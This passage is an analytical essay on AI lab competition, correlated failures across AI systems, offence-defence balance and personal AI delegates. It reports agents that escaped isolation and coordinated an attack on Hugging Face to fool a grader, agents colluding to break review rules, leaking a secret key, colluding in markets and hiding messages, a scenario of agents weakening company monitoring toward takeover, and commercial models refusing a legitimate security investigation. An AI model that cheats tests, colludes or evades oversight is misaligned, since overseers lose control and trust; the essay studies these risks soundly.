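Comparing labs works only if outsiders can see the relevant evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from this kind of work, but the problem's early origin supports its argument. Musk has suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, but they would have a commercial motive to exaggerate faults.

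Researchers should also find it easier to speak out when several labs are hiring, since they can leave one and still find work in the field. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. He could publish his warning without a rival lab's help, and people had reason to take it seriously because he had worked at Anthropic.

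Customers are a weaker check. They can leave a supplier whose product works badly, but they cannot easily tell whether its AI has hidden aims, and many of the people it might harm are not customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI with the drug industry, where companies compete fiercely but rarely race to cut safety. Drug makers must prove a medicine is safe before they sell it, they pay heavily if it injures people, and doctors prefer proven treatments. Competition is much safer when carelessly made products cannot reach the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that AI developers' voluntary measures work over the long term.

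### Why agreements get harder as labs multiply

A slowdown needs everyone who could take advantage of it to agree. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating each rival by about 2.5. If two evenly matched labs agree to slow down and one secretly gets a year ahead, its chance of winning the market rises by less than half, from 50% to 71%. With ten labs, the cheating lab's chance more than doubles, from 10% to 21%, and it also bears a smaller share of the danger.

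Smaller companies have a different objection. David Bellamy, who works on open-source AI at the Institute of Foundation Models, told reporters that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he estimates his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would catch up if the leaders halved their pace for a year while it kept going at full speed, but not if everyone had to slow down.

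An agreement that excludes followers may therefore fail within a year or so, while including them can protect the leaders from competition. Followers that learn mainly by copying would also slow down if the leaders did, so an agreement among only the leaders would last longer.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, claiming that the companies made such a deal. A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid much of this problem and could keep several labs in business to inspect one another.

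### Competition between labs and between states

A government can impose rules on all the labs in its own country, but no authority can reliably impose them on rival governments. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that threats of sabotage might restrain rival governments, though this would work only if each could see what the other was doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety.

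Rivalry with China also makes it harder to regulate American labs. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump has opposed the labs' proposed slowdown too.

But a lead over China could also give American labs time to work on safety, if they were not racing each other. Suppose the three best American labs are level and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind. If one American lab stops for two months to fix a safety problem, it falls two months behind the other two. If a national rule made all three stop for two months, none would fall behind the others, and they would still be five months ahead of the best Chinese lab.

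## Whether different AI systems fail independently or together

If one lab's AI is misaligned, other labs' systems can help people resist it, provided those systems are aligned. But if AI systems tend to fail together, having many of them could be nearly as dangerous as having one.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose five developers each have a powerful AI system, and each system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The chance that all five are misaligned is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

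Now suppose the developers all rely on the same training method, which has a 15% chance of misaligning every system at once. To keep each system's total risk at 20%, its risk when the method works must be about 5.9% (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.2). The chance that at least one system is misaligned is then

0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.941⁵) ≈ 37%

and the chance that all five are is about 15%. Each system is exactly as risky as before, but total failure is about 470 times as likely.

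| What it would take to cause a disaster | Independent risks | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned system | 67% | 37% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 15% |
| All five | 0.03% | 15% |

The chance that at least one system fails (top row) matters if one bad system can do the harm alone, as with an engineered pathogen. A shared cause lowers that chance because the failures happen together. The chance that all of them fail (bottom row) matters if one good system can expose or stop the others. People who want AIs to police one another are relying on this second chance being tiny, but even a 5% chance of a shared cause would raise it from 0.03% to 5%.

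Adding developers doesn't reduce the chance that all the systems are misaligned. With fifty systems and the same shared cause, that chance stays at 15%, while the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 37% to about 96%.

### Models often make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often different developers' systems give the same wrong answers, because nobody can yet measure how often the systems share hidden aims.

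Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 52% of them by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3). If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

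Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different kind of neural network might not be enough to avoid it.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. In one set of tests, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also shared many. One Google model and one from the company Writer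 agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Some of these shared errors come from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and faults in the test explained some of this agreement. But faulty questions seem too rare to explain the averages that Kim and colleagues found.

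Similar training is a more likely explanation for shared failures. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models built from similar data and with similar techniques tend to have the same blind spots, even when different companies sell them. Developers that train on a rival model's outputs may copy its faults along with its skills. Personality can also spread through training data, as the hostile "Sydney" character did when stories about it entered other models' data. It is unclear how many of the shared faults come from copying.

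Shared errors can matter even when no AI system is misaligned. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers that each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every employer (0.75²⁰). About 20% were, which is roughly the share that five or six employers with unrelated rankings would all have rejected. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable for the job, so shared errors account for only part of the difference.

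### Five inspectors with one blind spot

Labs could use AI systems to inspect one another's models, but an inspector that resembles the model it inspects may miss faults the two share. When Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of dozens of others, the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Meta model right 67% of the time, even though Meta's model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

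Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw. Each inspector has a 20% chance of missing the flaw if there is one, and never raises a false alarm.

- If one inspector clears the system, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.2%.
- If five independent inspectors clear it, the chance falls to about 0.004%.
- If the five share a blind spot, with the same odds as in the earlier example, it falls only to about 1.6%.

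Five similar inspectors are therefore barely better than one. Gradient Institute points out that their shared failure looks just like real agreement, so unanimous approval in an unfamiliar situation may be a reason to check again. It recommends adding human reviewers and simple rule-based checks, which are less likely to fail in the same way.

### Whether bad habits are shared too

Two models can make the same mistake about chemistry without having the same goals, so the studies of wrong answers are only indirect evidence about misalignment. Those studies also date from 2024 and 2025 and cover none of today's leading models. Recent experiments on how AI agents behave under pressure are more relevant.

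Researchers at Stanford University and Georgia Tech had pairs of agents do a series of tasks and check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading a complete log of the partner's actions, but the logs were too long to send. Both agents earned points when their verdicts were accurate, so following the rules meant rejecting good work and losing the points. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, agents colluded in 94% of the series. The ten models tested included ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Google's model usually negotiated openly, while Anthropic's often broke the rule without discussing it.

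The misbehavior was mild, since most of the work the models approved was correct. But models from competing companies responded to the same incentive in the same way, although the companies had not coordinated, so an incentive that leads one system to misbehave may affect all of them.

Models differed widely in another experiment, in which the company AE Studio asked coding agents to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret key. On a forum, 24 other agents offered a solution to any agent that would hand over the key and run an untrusted program. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the agents gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials, while models from DeepSeek and Z.AI accounted for many of the leaks.

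This is good evidence that different systems do not always fail together. It also suggests that training affects how well an agent resists pressure from other agents, so a developer may be able to correct the weakness. If one developer did, failures would become less correlated, at least until the others caught up.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

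Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They looked for a way to fool the program that would grade them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were searching for information about that program. They appointed coordinators, divided up the work and agreed on ways to veto risky steps. Some ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result.

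Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR describes one that stayed out because it recognised the activity as malicious. Others realised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but they joined it anyway.

The case for a joint takeover assumes that AI systems could find one another and agree on a plan without people noticing. The incident makes that assumption more believable, at least for copies of the same system. About 95% of the participants were copies of a single internal research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever led one agent to join was likely to lead the others to do the same.

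It is much weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. The agents had similar tasks and the same kind of goal, and had no gains to divide. They often understood very cryptic messages at once. METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing related work. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Even so, they sometimes ignored one another's vetoes or overwrote one another's work. They were trying to pass a test and did not set out to take power from people.

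collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a similar case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on public websites and shared answers to a research task. They were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. METR also mentions reports of unauthorised message boards among other companies' agents, so the tendency seems to extend beyond OpenAI. But agents that cooperate with others from the same company might not cooperate with another company's agents.

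The investigation shows how hard it is to find independent inspectors. METR had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the attack a major warning. To her, it feels more than halfway from the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August she expected that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models, until they controlled its research and governments depended on their work.

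Cotra's scenario begins inside a single company. Other companies' AI systems could still help people respond, unless similar groups had formed among them too. Her warning therefore partly supports having several developers, as long as their systems do not have the same fault.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal is more sceptical. It disclaims special expertise in AI, but sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It argues that training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards switched off.

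That is a plausible account of why the attack happened, and it gives developers several things to fix. But if ordinary training can teach agents to cheat and hide it, any developer that trains its models in a similar way may produce agents with the same habit. Many systems could then fail together, even if none has anything like a will of its own.

### When the partners are different models

Simulated markets provide some evidence about cooperation between different models. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had pairs of AI-run companies repeatedly decide how much to make of each of several products. Making more of a product lowers its price, so the companies can earn more at their customers' expense if each leaves some products to the other. They can reach this arrangement just by watching each other's output.

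Three of the six pairings combined different models, some from different providers. Across all six pairings, severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs that had no rules. Telling the models in writing not to collude made no reliable difference. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

The experiment shows that AI systems can work together against customers without being copies of one another. A takeover would be much harder to arrange. A company that breaks a market agreement can expect its partner to retaliate in the next round, but an AI that betrays its partners during a takeover might leave them no chance to respond, which makes a bargain among rival AIs harder to trust. Penalties would also be harder to apply because a plot, unlike market output, would not be public.

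Current agents have trouble working with independent partners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. Agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with clear instructions and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals, which is what rival AIs planning a takeover would be. But this weakness may not last, because Anthropic considers it crucial that agents learn to coordinate.

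### How to make collusion harder

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people could use powerful AI systems safely, even without fully trusting each one, if they arranged the systems so that collusion was hard. Collusion is harder to sustain when there are many systems and they differ in knowledge, abilities and goals. People can also make it harder by giving the systems opposing roles, limiting their communication and preventing them from building a shared memory of past dealings.

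Almost none of Drexler's conditions held in the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't refute his argument. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar goals, and they ran for days with a shared record of everything they had learned. But the attack does show how easily his conditions can fail in practice, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and the agents found a way to communicate anyway.

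Making systems different may be harder still. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to adopt whatever training methods work best for their rivals.

Governments have long experience of breaking up collusion among people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) explain that companies collude most easily when a few of them deal with one another repeatedly, can see and punish cheating, and face little outside scrutiny. Barriers to new competitors also make collusion easier. In France, three mobile phone companies avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. The original three then introduced cheap brands of their own.

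This is an argument for having more than three or four leading AI systems. But a new system is most useful if it differs from the existing ones, because one trained largely on their outputs might join their arrangement.

Authorities also reward the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion, along with agents dedicated to exposing it.

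Rewards for reporting a plot work much better if the conspirators differ from one another. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, a plot with ten members has about a 60% chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰), and one with a hundred members has only about a 0.6% chance. If the members are copies that all make the same choice, the plot has a 95% chance of staying secret, however many members it has.

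Asking agents directly may also help. In AE Studio's experiment, only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the secret key told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. An agent involved in a serious plot, however, would have a stronger reason to lie.

Punishing AI systems for collusion raises problems that courts do not face with people. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could make a small change to a banned model and release it as a new one. It can be hard to work out which agent caused the collusion, or to tell collusion from useful cooperation, and agents may learn to avoid detection. Some agents can already hide messages inside ordinary-looking text.

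Rewards and penalties also need a trustworthy enforcer. If a shared cause has misaligned every AI system, people would have to do the enforcing themselves, and they could do so only while they could still shut the systems down.

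## Whether defenders with AI can keep up with attackers with AI

Suppose training succeeds in most AI systems and only a few turn against people. A balance of power then protects people if the loyal systems can stop the others before they do irreversible harm. Having more loyal systems may not be enough, because some attacks take far fewer resources than the defences against them.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

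The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to do harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this ratio can change when both sides spend more.

A wall along half a border gives little protection because invaders can go around it, so paying for the other half much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

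Hidden software flaws work in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
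| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better AI tools help attackers at first and defenders later. A defender who finds every flaw is safe even from an attacker who spends ten times as much.

The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, though users may not install the fix for months. But its assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, even though the same similarity makes AI models poor at inspecting one another.

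More spending does not always end up favouring defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, about two missiles in an attack of ten get through, and about twenty in an attack of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defenders might eventually be able to stop every drone in a swarm, but are far from certain.

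So AI has no single balance between attackers and defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that even within hacking, working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the aim should be to help defenders either way.

### Buterin's plan to make defence easier

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants to speed up technologies that protect people better than they harm them, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. He groups them into four kinds:

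- physical defence, such as solar panels and batteries that keep working when the grid fails
- biological defence, such as air filters, rapid tests and vaccines
- cyber defence, such as secure hardware and mathematical proofs that a program behaves as intended
- information defence, such as Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts

He thinks decentralisation depends on defence. Switzerland could remain free and loosely governed partly because it is hard to invade. Where attacking is easy, he expects either constant war or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay too little attention to defence. They may prevent one group from ruling the world, but they have no good answer to catastrophic attacks or humanity losing power to AIs.

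The objection Buterin found most compelling was that these defences could take decades to build, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. His first response was to propose legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could keep its own army's AI running while everyone else's stopped. Consumer devices would be exempt.

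Such a cut would slow loyal AIs as much as disloyal ones, so if loyal systems outnumbered disloyal ones nine to one, they still would afterwards. Humans would be in a better position, because they would face perhaps 10,000 copies of an AI instead of a million. The plan also requires the chips to be in place before the crisis. And because a chip needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by mistake or as a threat, which should worry people who fear concentrated power. Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

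### Why defenders who obey the law are slower

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that loyal AI systems can stop rogue ones. He argues that defenders who obey the law are slower than an AI that doesn't, need permission to act, and have to protect everything. For example, a rogue AI can get more computing power by immediately breaking into other people's machines. A loyal AI has to wait for each owner's permission to search those machines for the intruder, and some owners will refuse. The intruder also needs to get into only one neglected hospital network or power station.

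Small differences in speed can matter a great deal. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how fast defenders detect an intruder with how fast the intruder gets past each layer of defence. In a simplified version, let v be the first speed divided by the second. The chance of getting past n layers unnoticed is then

(1 / (1 + v))ⁿ

With ten layers and v = 1, an intruder succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If AI makes the intruder four times as fast while detection stays the same, v falls to 0.25 and the intruder's chance of success rises to about 11%. The defender would need about 31 layers to bring that back to 0.1%.

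Defenders have an advantage too, because they own the systems under attack and can slow attacks down. A bank can require a person to approve large transfers, or lock an account after suspicious activity. Intruders also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Owners can give some permissions in advance, for instance by letting a security AI disconnect an infected machine without asking. This removes part of the delay Byrnes describes. But the more authority people give defensive AIs, the more they stand to lose if those AIs are misaligned.

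Defenders may also get some practice if AIs that expect to be deleted attack early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that people may then face attackers about as strong as they are, or weaker, before they face stronger ones.

### Software: finding flaws early and fixing them late

Open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a software company with early access to a closed model can search its own code for vulnerabilities before most attackers have an equally good tool.

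Mozilla did this with its Firefox browser, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. One release fixed 271 flaws found with the model's help, 180 of which Mozilla rated highly serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for using them. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". This looks like the later part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching favours the defender, though nobody knows how many flaws remain.

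But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes real attacks on the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed, and on another tool, Marimo, after less than ten hours.

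The capability lag gives much less protection at this stage, because attackers no longer need a model good enough to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, but Epoch AI's result suggests that attackers can build an attack from the fix alone.

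Even fast updates leave most people exposed for a while. If a fix reaches half the remaining users every three days, 91% are still vulnerable ten hours after its release. Many organisations are much slower. Axios explains that security teams often have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that organisations that write much of their own software also benefit less from the security work of companies such as Apple and Google, so they have to invest in their own security.

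Responding faster may be worth more than finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can pay for better discovery, faster response, or both. When attacks are cheapest, the defender does best by spending all the additional money on response. Compared with a plan that can improve only discovery, this cuts the expected time under an attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units.

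Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders a little more time. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. That delay is useful for a browser that updates automatically, but very short for a hospital whose scanners run on old software. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the leading American models at detecting vulnerabilities but well behind at building attacks, scoring 54.4% on one test against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

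### An open model in Hugging Face's defence

After Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, commercial models refused to help the company investigate, so it used an open model, GLM-5.2. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*, the company said that its requests contained real attack commands and that the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

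Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attackers' data and any exposed passwords inside the company. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct it with open models by the time the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks this shows why defenders need open models. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Fortune. He argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore safeguards anyway, and that releasing models openly is the fastest way to get those capabilities to defenders beyond the biggest companies.

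The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the case by claiming that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

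The two men are partly talking about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own AI hardware, so it could start using a new model in the middle of an emergency, which most hospitals could not do. Hugging Face also distributes open models and benefits from their popularity.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need a tool no supplier can switch off or block during an attack. It is weaker evidence for releasing the most dangerous models, because Hugging Face mainly needed help reading its records, which probably takes less ability than designing new attacks. Developers of closed models could solve much of the problem by approving trusted investigators in advance, although a small organisation might not think of applying until it was too late.

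### Biology: a disease spreads while people prepare

A contagious disease spreads by itself, but every part of the response takes work. People may travel and infect others before they feel ill, and doctors may mistake the first cases for flu. Scientists then have to identify the disease, test a vaccine on volunteers and make enough doses. Hospitals can run out of masks and other protective equipment while factories make more.

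In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin praised the speed of Covid vaccine development, which took less than a year. AI might shorten that, but most of the time went to testing and approval. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't approve it until December.

Suppose a new disease starts with 100 cases, and the number doubles every five days. If nothing slows it, there will be about 6,400 cases after 30 days, 410,000 after 60 and 26 million after 90. A vaccine developed in three months would be remarkably fast, but it would arrive too late for many people.

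Having better AI than attackers may not help defenders much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse attacks with pathogens, so their result about software should not be assumed to apply to biology.

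Buterin would rely on defences that work before anyone has identified the disease. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks in time, and most buildings filter their air. When the new virus appears, people carry pocket devices that detect it. About 60% of them wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away within two months.

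The arithmetic behind this is plausible. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other. If filtered air cuts that number from five to two, and precautions prevent 60% of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.8. Without the filters, the same precautions would cut the number only from five to two, and the outbreak would keep growing.

Biological defence can therefore succeed without protecting everybody, but most of it has to be in place before the attack. A lag of six or seven months may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is too short to refit a whole country's ventilation. Air filters would do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food, and an attacker who knew about the filters might choose such a disease.

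### When one failure is enough

Defenders rarely stop every attack, so it matters a lot whether people can recover from the ones that succeed. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of a hundred independent attacks, one attack will succeed on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A bank can bear the loss from a theft and improve its security afterward, but a 99% chance of stopping each attack is far too low if any one of them could kill billions of people.

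| Harm | Can people recover from one successful attack? | Could a balance contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, theft and ransomware | Usually | Yes, especially if fixes reach users quickly |
| Sabotage of hospitals or power grids | Usually, though people may die first | Probably, with backups and manual controls |
| Mass attacks by missiles or drones | Depends on the scale | Uncertain, and harder as the numbers grow if defenders cannot cover every approach |
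| A deadly, highly contagious pathogen | Perhaps not | Only if strong defences are already in place |
| Secret control of an AI company's systems or an army's weapons | Perhaps not | Only if someone notices before the intruder can block a shutdown |

The last row also describes a software problem, so good cyber defence in general does not make every cyberattack survivable. A bank can still respond after a thief steals its money, but a rogue AI that controlled its developer's monitoring, as in Cotra's scenario, could hide the evidence of its attack.

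An attacker can also choose which technology to use. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if nanotechnology turned out to favour defence, a hostile superintelligence would use something else. Similarly, a determined attacker facing excellent software security may turn to biological attacks.

An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips would have a reason not to kill them. Terrorists might not hold back, and an AI with enough robots to replace human workers might not either. Someone who trusts AI to protect software can therefore still want to restrict access to dangerous biological capabilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

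## Whether personal AI delegates would keep individuals powerful

Nearly everyone will deal with companies and governments that use AI. Supporters of personal delegates want each person to have their own AI agent for those dealings. It would bargain over prices and contracts, help its user vote, keep watch on officials and bring legal claims. Whether this would keep people powerful depends on whom the agent really serves and what its user has to bargain with.

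### Making it cheap to strike a deal

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most detailed case for delegates. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy.

A drummer practises in the evening, which keeps her neighbour awake. Practising is worth $50 an evening to the drummer, and quiet is worth $80 to the neighbour. If the law lets the drummer play, the neighbour can pay her $65 to stop, which leaves each of them $15 better off. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the drummer would have to offer at least $80 to play, which is more than playing is worth to her. The evening is quiet in both cases, but the law determines whether the neighbour has to pay for it.

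Now suppose that negotiating and checking that the drummer keeps her word would cost $40 in time and trouble. The deal would gain the two of them only $30 in total, so they don't make it, and the neighbour lies awake. If their AI agents could do the same work for $1, the deal would be worthwhile again.

Krier applies this to larger conflicts. A delivery company's agent could pay residents a fee to send a diesel truck down their street, or take another route if a family with an asthmatic child asked for too much. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could almost instantly form a coalition and name a single price. On questions that money should not decide, such as a neighbourhood's character, each person's agent would have an equal vote.

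People can still lie about what they want when bargaining is easy. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners and would pay up to $1 million in total, and each owner would accept $50,000. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter their minimums into a shared program, which makes one offer at a common price. He thinks this rewards honesty, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and would not raise an owner's own payment. But if every owner has to agree, the highest minimum sets the price. An owner who claims to need $90,000 gets $90,000, and one who claims to need $120,000 prevents the deal. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which would help discourage exaggeration. At 1% a year, someone who blocked a development by valuing a house at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

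He expects that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. A reader replied that some of these costs are useful because paying them shows what people really want or can do. AI already lets job seekers send masses of customised applications, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Courts could have similar trouble if every agent could file a claim for almost nothing.

### Personal superintelligence and the intelligence curse

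In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals. He says others in the industry want a central superintelligence to automate all valuable work, with humanity living "on a dole of its output". Meta would deliver its personal AI through its own products, including glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

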